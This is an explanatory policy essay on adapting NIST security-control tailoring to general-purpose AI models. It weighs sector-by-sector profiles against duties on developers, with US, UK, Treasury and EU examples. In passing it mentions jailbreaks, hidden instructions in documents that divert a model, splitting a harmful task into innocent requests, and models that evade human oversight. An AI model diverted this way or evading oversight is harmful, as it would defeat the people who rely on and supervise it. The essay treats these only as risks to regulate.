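# Can sector-by-sector tailoring of risk controls work for general-purpose AI models?

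## How security controls are tailored, and what a general-purpose model changes

In information security, tailoring means adapting a standard set of safeguards, called controls, to a particular organisation or computer system. A control can be a log of who opened which file, a locked server room, a test before new software goes live, or a plan for restoring service after a fire. US federal agencies start from a shared list of controls and take the part that matches the harm a failure could do. They then remove, replace or add controls, and specify their details, until the set fits the system.

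Many governments want to manage the risks of artificial intelligence in a similar way, with health, banking, energy and other sectors each fitting controls to their own uses. But one general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and go into many different products, may serve hospitals, banks, power companies and the public at once. Whether tailoring can work in that case depends a good deal on what it was designed to do, so the details of the federal method matter.

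### From possible harm to a starting list

The method dates to 2002, when Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act. The act required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write standards for sorting federal systems by risk and to set minimum requirements for each class. Under NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), agencies must comply and cannot get a waiver. Systems for intelligence work, military command and similar purposes follow separate rules. State governments and companies can choose to adopt the method.

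The shared list is NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). It has twenty families of controls, from access control to supply chain risk. Many controls have numbered enhancements that strengthen or extend them. For example, CP-2 requires a contingency plan, and CP-2(1) requires coordinating that plan with related ones. No agency implements the whole catalogue, and a rating determines which part an agency starts from.

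NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) requires an agency to begin rating a system by identifying each type of information on it and estimating the damage from three kinds of loss. A loss of confidentiality is unauthorised disclosure, a loss of integrity is unauthorised change or destruction, and a loss of availability is disruption of access. The potential impact is low if the agency would expect a limited adverse effect, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. One criterion is harm to people. Significant harm counts as moderate unless someone dies or suffers a life-threatening injury, which makes the rating high.

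A system usually holds several types of information, and they rarely carry the same ratings. NIST's answer is the "high water mark": the highest value wins. The agency applies it twice. For each of the three objectives, the system takes the highest rating of any information on it. The agency then takes the highest of the three results as the impact level of the whole system:

impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

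One of NIST's examples is a power plant's control system, which distributes electricity to a large military installation. Its sensor readings need no confidentiality, but their integrity and availability both rate high. The system also holds routine administrative records, which rate low in all three categories. Together, these give the system a low rating for confidentiality and high ratings for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because disclosing how the system works would do more harm than the initial rating reflected. A single high rating makes the whole system high-impact, including its administrative records.

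NIST justifies the rule on the grounds that compromising one security objective usually affects the others. An intruder who steals an administrator's password to read files can generally also alter them or shut the system down. The rule over-protects in some cases, and tailoring exists partly to correct for that.

The impact level determines the control baseline, the predefined set of controls a system starts with. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) has three security baselines and a privacy baseline that applies at every impact level. Four entries on contingency planning illustrate how the security baselines grow.

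| Control or enhancement | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-2, contingency plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CP-2(1), coordinate with related plans | No | Yes | Yes |
| CP-2(2), capacity planning | No | No | Yes |
| CP-2(7), coordinate with external service providers | No | No | No |

Penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, is included only at the high level. A large part of the catalogue, like the last row of the table, belongs to no baseline and applies only if an agency chooses it. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page that NIST keeps current, reports that the August 2025 release of the catalogue left the baselines unchanged.

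### Six ways to change a baseline

An agency must implement every control in its baseline unless NIST's tailoring guidance allows an exception. The guidance covers six activities, only some of which shorten the list of controls.

Organisations identify common controls largely to avoid duplicating work. A common control is one that a single party runs and other systems "inherit", meaning that they rely on it instead of running their own. For example, forty servers in one guarded building can all rely on the same guards. The provider may be outside the organisation, and a system may inherit part of a control and supply the rest itself. The provider has to keep its assessment results available, and two people on the receiving side still have to judge whether the protection is good enough: the system owner, who is responsible for building and running the system, and the authorising official,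 a senior figure who formally accepts the risk of operating it.

Scoping removes controls that do not apply. A system with no wireless network does not need rules for wireless networks, and a printer or a single-user machine does not need all the controls that a shared server needs. An agency may also scope out a control that would interfere with its mission or endanger people.

When a control applies but the agency cannot implement it, or can do so only at an unreasonable cost, the agency may choose a compensating control, a substitute meant to give comparable protection. An office too small to divide sensitive duties between two employees might audit its one employee more often. Where a self-locking screen would be a nuisance or a hazard, as in some real-time operations, the agency can tighten physical security instead. The agency has to explain why it could not implement the original control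 and how the substitute meets the requirement, and it has to accept any remaining risk.

The other tailoring activities fill in details or add controls. Many controls contain blanks, such as how often to run a test or whom to notify, and the agency assigns the values. It also adds controls to the baseline where its own risks require them, and writes the extra specification engineers need to implement a control, without changing the control's intent.

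NIST lets agencies consider cost, schedule and performance when they tailor controls, but it doesn't let them remove controls arbitrarily. An agency must account for every control in the baseline, record the reason for each removal in the system's security and privacy plans, and have responsible officials approve those plans. It may not remove controls that implement an applicable law or regulation, and the White House budget office can bar agencies from removing other particular controls. How well agencies follow these rules has to be judged from audit records.

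The rules for national security systems are more explicit about resources. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), bars an agency from dropping a control because it lacks the resources to satisfy it. The control still applies, and the agency records the gap. This keeps controls the agency can't satisfy distinct from those it doesn't need, which would look the same on a checklist if both were removed.

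### Removing one control: a worked example

Consider a contracting office that runs a system for large purchases, another of the examples in NIST's 2004 standard. The system holds sensitive contract information from before the call for bids, along with routine administrative records. Managers rate the contract information moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. The administrative records rate low throughout. The system's security category is therefore:

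{(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

This is a moderate-impact system under the high water mark, so the office starts from the moderate baseline, which includes CP-2(1). But CP-2(1) concerns keeping a service running, and the office has already concluded that an outage would do only limited harm.

NIST gives CP-2(1), which requires the office to coordinate its contingency plan with others, as an example of an enhancement that may be dropped. It supports only availability, and it appears in the moderate baseline but not the low one. The office may drop it if the change reflects the availability rating before the high water mark was applied, is supported by a risk assessment, and does not weaken the protection of security-relevant information in the system. The office would still need a contingency plan under CP-2.

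The security plan records the three ratings and the resulting impact level, names the moderate baseline, and shows CP-2(1) as removed. It also explains that the enhancement was removed because it serves only availability, which is rated low, and because the low baseline does not include it. The risk assessment supports this decision. NIST's 2006 standard lists chief information officers, senior information security officers and authorising officials as examples of suitable approvers. The catalogue's control on system plans, PL-2 in the planning (*PL*) family, is more specific. It requires a rationale for tailoring decisions, and the authorising official or a designated representative must approve the plan before anyone carries it out. *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026) now guides agencies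 on the format of such plans, replacing a guide from 2006.

Few controls are candidates for this kind of downgrade. NIST lists 39 controls and enhancements that support only availability, 10 that support only confidentiality and 7 that support only integrity. The contracting office cannot use a low availability rating to weaken its access rules or audit logs.

The national security community chose not to use the high water mark. CNSS keeps the three ratings separate, so the same system would be labeled M-M-L and draw its controls accordingly. Three levels for each of three objectives give 27 possible ratings, compared with three impact levels in the civilian scheme. CNSS considers the added specificity worth having because it leaves less to tailor afterwards.

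Either way, the office can justify its decision in a couple of sentences, because it knows what information the system holds, who uses it and how much harm an outage would do. Tailoring depends heavily on that knowledge.

### What the baselines leave out

NIST bases its baselines on stated assumptions about a typical system. It assumes that information stays useful for days or weeks, that the system has many users, that some information is off limits even to people with authorised access to the system, and that computing is networked and general-purpose. It also assumes that the organisation has the staff, structure and money to implement the controls, which it considers generally true of federal agencies but doubtful for small towns, first responders and small businesses. Where an assumption fails, some controls may not apply, and the agency can tailor the baseline accordingly.

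More important here are the conditions that the baselines do not address. NIST lists these:

- insiders who pose a threat to their own organisation
- advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-resourced attackers who get into a network and stay there
- classified information
- information that needs special protection under a law or policy
- systems that communicate across security domains, for example between a classified network and an open one

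If any of these conditions holds, the agency probably needs more controls and has to add them itself. It must identify the condition in a risk assessment, find suitable controls in the catalogue, set their values and write them into the plan. The baselines do cover some of these conditions in part. For example, all three security baselines include staff training on insider threats, though none includes the training on advanced persistent threats. The national security baselines assume both threats are present, but CNSS describes the resulting protection as minimal and still leaves classified information and cross-domain traffic to be handled separately.

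An agency that removes a baseline control must record its reason, but the guidance doesn't require it to explain, control by control, why it didn't add controls that were never in the baseline. Tailoring is therefore much better at preventing unjustified removals than at getting agencies to add the controls they need. That may be tolerable in a mature field with a long catalogue of controls. With a newer technology, whose risks nobody has finished listing, deciding what to add is likely to be harder than deciding what to remove.

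Agencies can make some of these additions for a whole class of systems at once by using an overlay, which is a reusable set of tailoring decisions for a community, a technology or a kind of use. An overlay never applies to just one system, and it may be stricter or looser than the baseline it modifies. NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview* lists health care, finance, transportation and energy among the sectors that might use one, along with technologies such as cloud computing and settings such as space. An overlay for industrial control systems has existed for years, and NIST has been developing a set for AI.

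Overlays are the closest thing in the federal system to controls set by sector, but they can conflict. NIST warns that widely divergent overlays on the same topic can be counterproductive. A single system may also fall under several overlays at once, and one may add a control that another removes. For national security systems, CNSS leaves such conflicts to the authorising official and the senior privacy official, working with the owners of the system and its information. This works because someone has the authority to decide for the whole system.

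### One model, many deployers

A general-purpose AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces for a given input. Training adjusts the weights over enormous amounts of data until the outputs are useful. The organisation that trains the model is the developer. It may keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send requests over the internet, or it may publish them for anyone to download. An organisation that uses the model in its own product or work is a deployer. One developer can have many deployers, all relying on the same weights.

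The model, the product and the deployment are distinct. The model is the set of weights. A product combines the model with software and other components, such as standing instructions sent with every request, documents the model can search, tools it can operate, and filters on its inputs and outputs. A deployment is a product in use in one place, with its own users and data, and with or without people checking the results.

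Suppose a software company uses a general-purpose model to build a product that drafts discharge summaries for hospitals. One hospital has a doctor read and sign every draft, while another sends the drafts straight to patients. The danger to patients differs even though both hospitals use the same product. A bank also answers complaints with a different product built on the same model, and a member of the public asks the model developer's own chatbot about chest pain. Much of the risk comes from how the model is deployed, which is the best reason to think that some tailoring is appropriate for general-purpose models.

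Other properties come with the weights and depend heavily on how the developer trained the model, such as whether it will explain how to make a poison, or how easily a hidden instruction in a document can divert it from its task. The product company can add filters and the hospital can restrict who uses the tool, but neither can retrain a model that runs on somebody else's computers. A deployer that downloads the weights can alter them, but this changes only its own copy.

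Federal tailoring was made for information systems, which NIST defines as "a discrete set of information resources" organised for a purpose such as processing or sharing information. Each system has an owner, who is responsible for everything from procurement to maintenance, and an authorising official, who accepts the risk. The hospital's deployment fits that description well enough that the hospital could already rate it and tailor its controls. The underlying model does not fit, because responsibility for it is split between a developer that decides how the weights change and many deployers that decide what the weights are used for. No one acts as the authorising official for all the uses together.

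Controls can still be tailored to each sector when sectors share technology. Hospitals and banks already run the same operating systems and rent space in the same data centres, and the federal method handles this shared technology through common controls and overlays. But applying three parts of the method to a general-purpose model raises problems that do not arise with a data centre.

A general-purpose model is hard to rate because an agency bases an impact level on the information on a particular system, and the model has no fixed list of information types or uses. If a regulator applied the high water mark, the highest rating across all uses, to the model as a whole, a single use with lives at stake would make the model high-impact. A recipe app would then start from the same baseline of controls as an intensive care unit. If the regulator rated each deployment separately, the recipe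 app would get a sensible rating, but ten thousand low-impact deployments would still be rated low because the high water mark doesn't add ratings together.

General-purpose models can also fail in ways that NIST's security ratings do not cover. The ratings measure impact as the effect of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model can tell a patient the wrong dose of a drug even when nobody has leaked, tampered with or interrupted anything. That error is not a loss of integrity in NIST's sense, which refers to unauthorised changes to information and not to whether an answer is true. Tailoring controls for AI therefore requires its own account of what can go wrong and how badly, beyond what the security catalogue provides.

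The contracting office could justify dropping CP-2(1) in writing because it could see everything relevant to that decision. The hospital might want to drop a test of whether the model gives useful help with chemical weapons, arguing that only its clinicians can access the tool. That reason is sound for the hospital but has no bearing on other users of the same weights. If every deployer reasons the same way, each will have documented its decision properly, but nobody will have run the test.

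The natural federal answer would be to make the test a common control, with the developer as provider and every deployer inheriting the result. NIST expressly allows inheritance from external parties. But this arrangement depends on the provider sharing its assessment results and an official being able to judge them, and a small clinic may have little chance of obtaining or evaluating the results. Even CP-2(7), the enhancement on coordinating contingency plans with external service providers, is in none of the baselines. The reasons for a tailoring decision can also become outdated. CNSS cautions that an agency cannot settle the sufficiency of its controls once for a system's whole life, because the use of the system evolves. With a hosted model, the system can also change while its use stays the same, whenever the developer puts a new version behind the same connection.

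### The question and three answers

There are three main positions on whether many sectors that rely on the same AI model can each fit controls to their own uses without leaving any serious risk unaddressed.

The bodies that already oversee hospitals, banks and power companies should each draw up a profile, a set of risks and controls for AI in their own field, because the harm AI can cause depends on how it is used.

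The main safeguards should apply to the model and bind its developer, because only the developer can test and change the weights that all its deployers rely on.

Everyone should start from a shared baseline of controls, divided between developers and deployers, and each sector should adjust that baseline for its own uses with overlays.

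## The case for setting controls sector by sector

In the discharge-summary example, the danger to patients depended on whether a doctor checked the drafts, which would not surprise safety engineers in older fields. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. They call this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety, the usual concern of people who study the most capable AI models, covers matters that don't depend on one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb.

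People who want each sector to set its own controls think most risk control should happen where models are used rather than where they are developed. They argue that the same output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and that existing regulators know the harms in their sectors and have legal powers to address them. They also object that uniform rules burden low-risk uses, and that rules about a technology go out of date faster than rules about results.

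### The same email, honest or criminal

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, illustrate the point about context with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. An attacker asks a language model for a message about an urgent project deadline that tells the recipient to click a link. An honest project manager might send the same message. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker prepares separately and never shows to the model. To make the model refuse to write phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails, so legitimate users such as marketing departments would lose the tool too.

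The attacker has in effect split one harmful job into parts and given the model only an innocent one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone running a disinformation campaign can likewise ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They also note that someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so guaranteeing that a model never helped would mean having it refuse all bioengineering requests. None of these attackers needs a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to break its own rules, so making the rules harder to break would not stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

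Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. Reproducing copyrighted text from memory is another exception. They consider their argument weaker for accidents, bias and attacks that feed a model deceptive input, and they accept that studying the model makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on its wrong answers about law or medicine. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, builds on cases like these to argue that some safeguards work best on the model and others in the product or the deployment, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't call model-level work useless.

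Part of the 2024 essay's argument also depends on facts that can change. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on making pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard steps were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Each new generation of models has to be tested for whether it helps with those steps. The point about missing context should hold for longer, though it weakens when a model does more of the job itself. A model that builds the web page as well as writing the email has more information about what the email is for.

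The essay is a good argument against relying on a model's training alone, but a weaker one for setting controls by sector. Phishing emails reach nurses, bank clerks and pensioners alike, and the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, do not fall under any one sector's regulator. They also want whoever hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it, because a host can review hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone. For many commercial models, the host is the developer. The case for sector regulation is stronger where a legitimate organisation uses a model and the danger is a mistake, as in the hospital, and the older tradition of safety engineering supports that case better than the phishing example does.

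### Knowledge, cost and rules that last

A bank supervisor knows how lenders mistreat borrowers and can already examine a bank's records, just as a medical regulator knows how faulty devices injure patients and can already act against their manufacturers. A new AI agency would have to acquire this kind of knowledge in dozens of fields at once, and Congress would have to give it powers that other agencies already hold. Supporters of the sector approach, which the UK government has also favoured, argue that this would duplicate existing work and cause a long delay. However, a regulator's authority over the firms in its sector does not automatically extend to AI developers, such as the company that trained a bank's model.

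Setting controls by sector can keep costs down for low-risk uses. A rule strict enough for an intensive care unit could make a recipe app not worth offering, and the app escapes that rule if each sector chooses its own controls. But legislators can also tailor rules by company size or model capability, so the cost argument supports tailoring in general, not only by sector. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July 2026, puts duties on AI developers and makes them heavier for bigger companies. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, praised it because it "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates", according to the Office of Representative Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

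The same bill bears on the claim that technical rules age badly. Policymakers often decide which models to regulate by counting the arithmetic operations used to train them. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that policymakers had settled on 10²⁶ operations rather arbitrarily, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same number two years later. Its sponsors expect the number to become outdated, since the bill would let a federal official raise it (Office of Representative Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). But the summary mentions no power to lower it, and raising the threshold would not help if developers learned to train a dangerous model with fewer operations.

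Rules about results avoid this problem. A law against deceiving customers applies equally whether a clerk, a template or a model produced the letter, and nobody has to rewrite it when the technology changes. But enforcement usually comes after the harm. That may be acceptable for a wrongly refused loan, which the bank can reconsider. It is much less acceptable for the cases the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have in mind, such as a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people.

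### What the White House asked Congress to do

The Trump administration recommended the sector approach to Congress on 20 March 2026, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI, and instead to support AI applications in particular sectors through "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards. It also asked Congress to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

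The advice comes with a proposal to override many state AI laws. States would keep their general laws against fraud and consumer harm, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls an "inherently interstate phenomenon", or penalise developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. The R Street Institute, in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, supports a single national standard on economic and geopolitical grounds.

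Together, these proposals leave little regulation of the model itself. Sector bodies would oversee applications, but states could not regulate model development, and no new federal body would do so. The White House wants national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand the most capable models and plan for their dangers, partly by consulting developers. This would not require developers to adopt any particular control.

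The White House also wants protections for children that apply across sectors. It calls for age checks, and for features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, on any AI service that minors are likely to use. A teenager may face the same danger in a homework tool, a game or a general chatbot, so a rule for one industry would miss much of it.

### What Congress has done since

Congress had not turned the recommendations into law by early December 2026. On the day they were released, Axios described them in *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) as a list of priorities with no bill attached, and predicted that anything like them would be very hard to pass. The law firm Proskauer reported that the administration wanted a law by the end of the year. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* recounts two earlier setbacks. In 2025 the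 Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and House Republicans then failed to attach the ban to a defence bill.

The main proposals since March have focused on developers. A draft that circulated in June dealt mainly with companies that build the most powerful models and did not directly cover most deployers, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Roll Call reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years but left those on use and deployment in place.

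The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with power to make rules for developers, which is hard to reconcile with the advice against a new rulemaking body. Its sponsors share the White House's dislike of a patchwork of state laws, and the bill would stop states from adding their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and organisations use and deploy AI, so the sponsors would keep rules for uses alongside rules for models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists the bill as pending in committee, where it was referred on the day it was introduced.

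Senators also moved towards this approach. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of some models. The negotiators had not published any text. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both the lack of consensus and President Trump's continuing opposition to regulation.

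The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader Battle*). Senator John Hickenlooper has written to the candidates for leader asking for a plan that includes outside evaluation and clear rules for AI companies (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Neither proposal follows the White House's preference for relying on sector regulators. But until Congress passes a law, those regulators and the states have to use the powers they already have, so the sector approach continues partly because nothing has replaced it.

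### A sector profile in practice: the Treasury's framework for finance

Finance has gone further than general advice. In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, along with a lexicon of AI terms. More than 100 financial institutions, the Cyber Risk Institute and a council that represents the financial sector helped develop the framework, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations in any industry, and keeps its structure.

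The profile has 230 control objectives, each of which states what a safeguard should achieve and leaves the firm to choose or design it. The objectives cover governance, data, model development, validation, monitoring, outside suppliers and consumer protection. Lowenstein Sandler notes that many of them call for a named owner and for evidence that would stand up in an audit. An examiner can therefore check more than a general promise to use AI responsibly.

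Cooley, in *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, explains how a firm narrows the list. The firm first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. A matrix then sorts the control objectives by stage of adoption, so that the firm can match its work to its stage. A news summary, *US Treasury publishes AI risk Guidebook for financial institutions* (2026), describes three of the stages:

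- minimal, for limited use in low-risk areas or isolated systems
- evolving, for more complex systems, including some that handle sensitive data or depend on outside services
- embedded, for AI that plays a significant part in the firm's operations and decisions

A firm at an early stage does not have to put every control in place at once. More controls apply as its use of AI grows.

The bank that uses a general-purpose model to answer complaints would probably belong at the evolving stage, because complaints contain sensitive data and the product depends on an outside service. The bank would take the objectives for that stage, decide how to meet each one, assign people to the work and keep the evidence. It might monitor whether some groups of customers get worse answers, and plan how staff would handle complaints if the service failed.

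This resembles federal tailoring, but the Treasury's questionnaire starts from how far the whole firm has adopted AI rather than how much damage a failure of one system could do. The two measures will often give similar results, since a firm that uses AI everywhere has more to lose. They could differ for a small lender whose only use of AI is one isolated system that decides who gets a mortgage. Its adoption would be limited, but a rejected applicant could be seriously harmed, so the lender would need to consider more than its adoption stage.

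A bank that buys a model from outside has to work through the framework's objectives on third-party risk. The framework is voluntary and creates no new legal duties for the bank or the developer, but ZwillGen, in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), expects it to become a reference point in examinations, supplier oversight and contract negotiations. The developer would then face pressure indirectly, as examiners ask the bank for evidence and the bank asks its supplier. A large bank may be able to insist on test results and advance notice of changes, but a small credit union, which the framework is also meant to serve, may have to accept the supplier's terms.

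The Treasury partnership plans six publications, and Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* lists fraud and digital identity among their subjects. The framework is good evidence that a well-organised sector can write a detailed profile for AI. But finance is a favourable case, because its firms are rich, they have long been used to examination, and industry bodies could do much of the drafting.

### What has to be true for this to work

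The sector approach depends on several conditions, and evidence could count against each of them.

- The most serious harms must depend mainly on how an organisation uses a model. If the same weights fail in the same way in hospitals, banks and homes, each sector would be trying to fix a fault that only the developer can reach.
- Every serious use must fall under some regulator with the power to act. The hardest case is someone who asks a general chatbot about chest pain, with no hospital or doctor involved.
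- Sector bodies must have the staff and expertise to find AI risks, write profiles for them and revise those profiles as models change. Sectors with less money and weaker supervision than finance are the real test.
- Deployers must be able to get test results and notice of changes from developers, and must know enough to judge what they receive.
- Somebody must run the tests that every sector has a good reason to leave out, and notice when harms that look small in each sector become large in total.

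## The case for setting controls on the model itself

Supporters of controls on the model itself argue that some duties have to fall on the developer because nobody further down the chain can carry them out. A hospital can justify skipping a chemical-weapons test if only its clinicians can use the tool, but somebody still has to run the test. Supporters would make that the developer's legal duty. Few of them want the developer to be responsible for everything, since it can't know whether a doctor will sign each discharge summary.

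### What only the developer can do

By the time a deployer gets a model, the developer has already decided to release it. A bank that tests the model can refuse to use it, but can't keep it off the market. The developer can test during training, compare versions, and examine the model before teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. That last test shows what an attacker would gain by defeating the refusals, and a bank that rents access to the finished model can't run that test.

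The developer can also act on what it finds by retraining the model, delaying its release, limiting who gets access or abandoning it. If the developer hosts the model, one correction reaches every deployment. Suppose a hidden instruction in a document can divert the model from its task. Ten thousand deployers could each write a filter, but some filters would be poor and many deployers would never hear of the problem, whereas the developer could retrain the model once for all of them. The developer loses most of this advantage if it publishes the weights, because it can't recall the copies or make anyone update them. Testing before release therefore matters far more for those models.

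Some harms involve no regulated deployer. A person planning an attack can use the developer's own chatbot or run downloaded weights on a home computer, and no health or banking supervisor has authority over either. A developer may also use a new model internally for months before selling it. If the model caused damage in that time, regulators would have no customer in any sector to hold responsible.

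### The UK's doubts about its own approach

The UK government chose the sector approach and then described the gap in it. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, proposed regulating the use of AI rather than the technology. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The government would create no new AI regulator and, at first, pass no new law.

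Even in this plan, the government accepted that uses of AI can cut across regulators' remits, and it promised a central team within government to look for risks across the whole economy. It also expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to have regard to the five principles.

Eleven months later, the UK government published its response to the consultation on the white paper under the same title, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). The government kept the sector approach for the large majority of AI systems, but conceded that it "may miss significant risks posed by highly capable general-purpose systems" and leave their developers unaccountable.

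The government gave several reasons. A flaw in one model could cause harm across the economy, for example if services in both healthcare and recruitment use the same biased model. General-purpose systems did not fit within any one regulator's remit. Many regulators struggled to enforce existing rules against the companies that train the models. They could reach the organisations that deploy the models, but those organisations might be badly placed to find or fix the problem. The data protection, competition and medical device regulators were exceptions because they already had some powers over developers.

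A hypothetical case in the response shows how the law can hold the wrong company responsible. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which built it on a foreign developer's model. The model was trained on biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who brings a discrimination claim. Equality law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it knows least about the fault and can do least to correct it. The developer, which could correct it, may face no claim.

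The UK government still did not propose a bill. It preferred voluntary commitments for now, and seven leading companies had already published safety policies at its request. It would legislate only if voluntary measures and existing powers were not enough, and if it could reduce the risk without unduly holding back innovation and competition. It also admitted that voluntary arrangements would become harder to run as more companies built highly capable systems.

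Labour won the election that July. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models, as Deniston, Edwards and Bond reported in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. No such bill followed. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted that AI legislation was conspicuously absent from the next programme, in May 2026. The government had instead put AI measures into reforms for particular sectors, including a legal framework for police use of facial recognition, according to DLA Piper's *UK: The King's Speech 2026 – cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026).

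Attitudes changed again in the autumn. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said the country could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider using a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight.

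An amendment to that bill followed a week later, and accounts of it differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and more detailed rules to come. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the amendment, argues that it would go much further. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and the government could inspect the developer and require it to test its models. On Smith's reading, the UK would use a law about essential services to reach developers anywhere in the world. But the power would depend on an essential service using the model, so a chatbot used only by the public could fall outside it.

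The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of the most capable models. The AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, tests new models, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. It has no guaranteed access before release, and nobody has to act if its assessment differs from the developer's. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on developers' safety claims, controls on models that developers use internally, and a power to halt deployment. It recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

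Ministers have so far declined to legislate and want international agreement first, through the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a UK law on the most capable models and a legal duty to have them independently tested before release. His main reason is that developers might respond by withholding their best models from Britain, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

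The UK has passed laws on particular uses, such as the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 for self-driving cars, but it has no general law requiring developers to test their models or report what they find. Reynolds's argument about bargaining power gives a medium-sized country a reason to hesitate, but it does not rebut the government's 2024 finding that sector regulators may miss serious risks.

### The EU adds a chapter on models

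The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, also sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few purposes and put heavy duties on systems meant for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and running critical infrastructure. Most other systems had light duties or none. A general-purpose model fitted this scheme badly because it has no single intended purpose. Its developer could have argued that whoever put it to a high-risk use was responsible.

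ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the problem much harder to ignore. Governments and the European Parliament added provisions on general-purpose AI during the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly objected, arguing that the risk lay in applications and that codes of conduct would be enough for the models themselves. The Act that became law in 2024 nevertheless regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, alongside its rules on uses.

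Every developer that offers such a model in the EU has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

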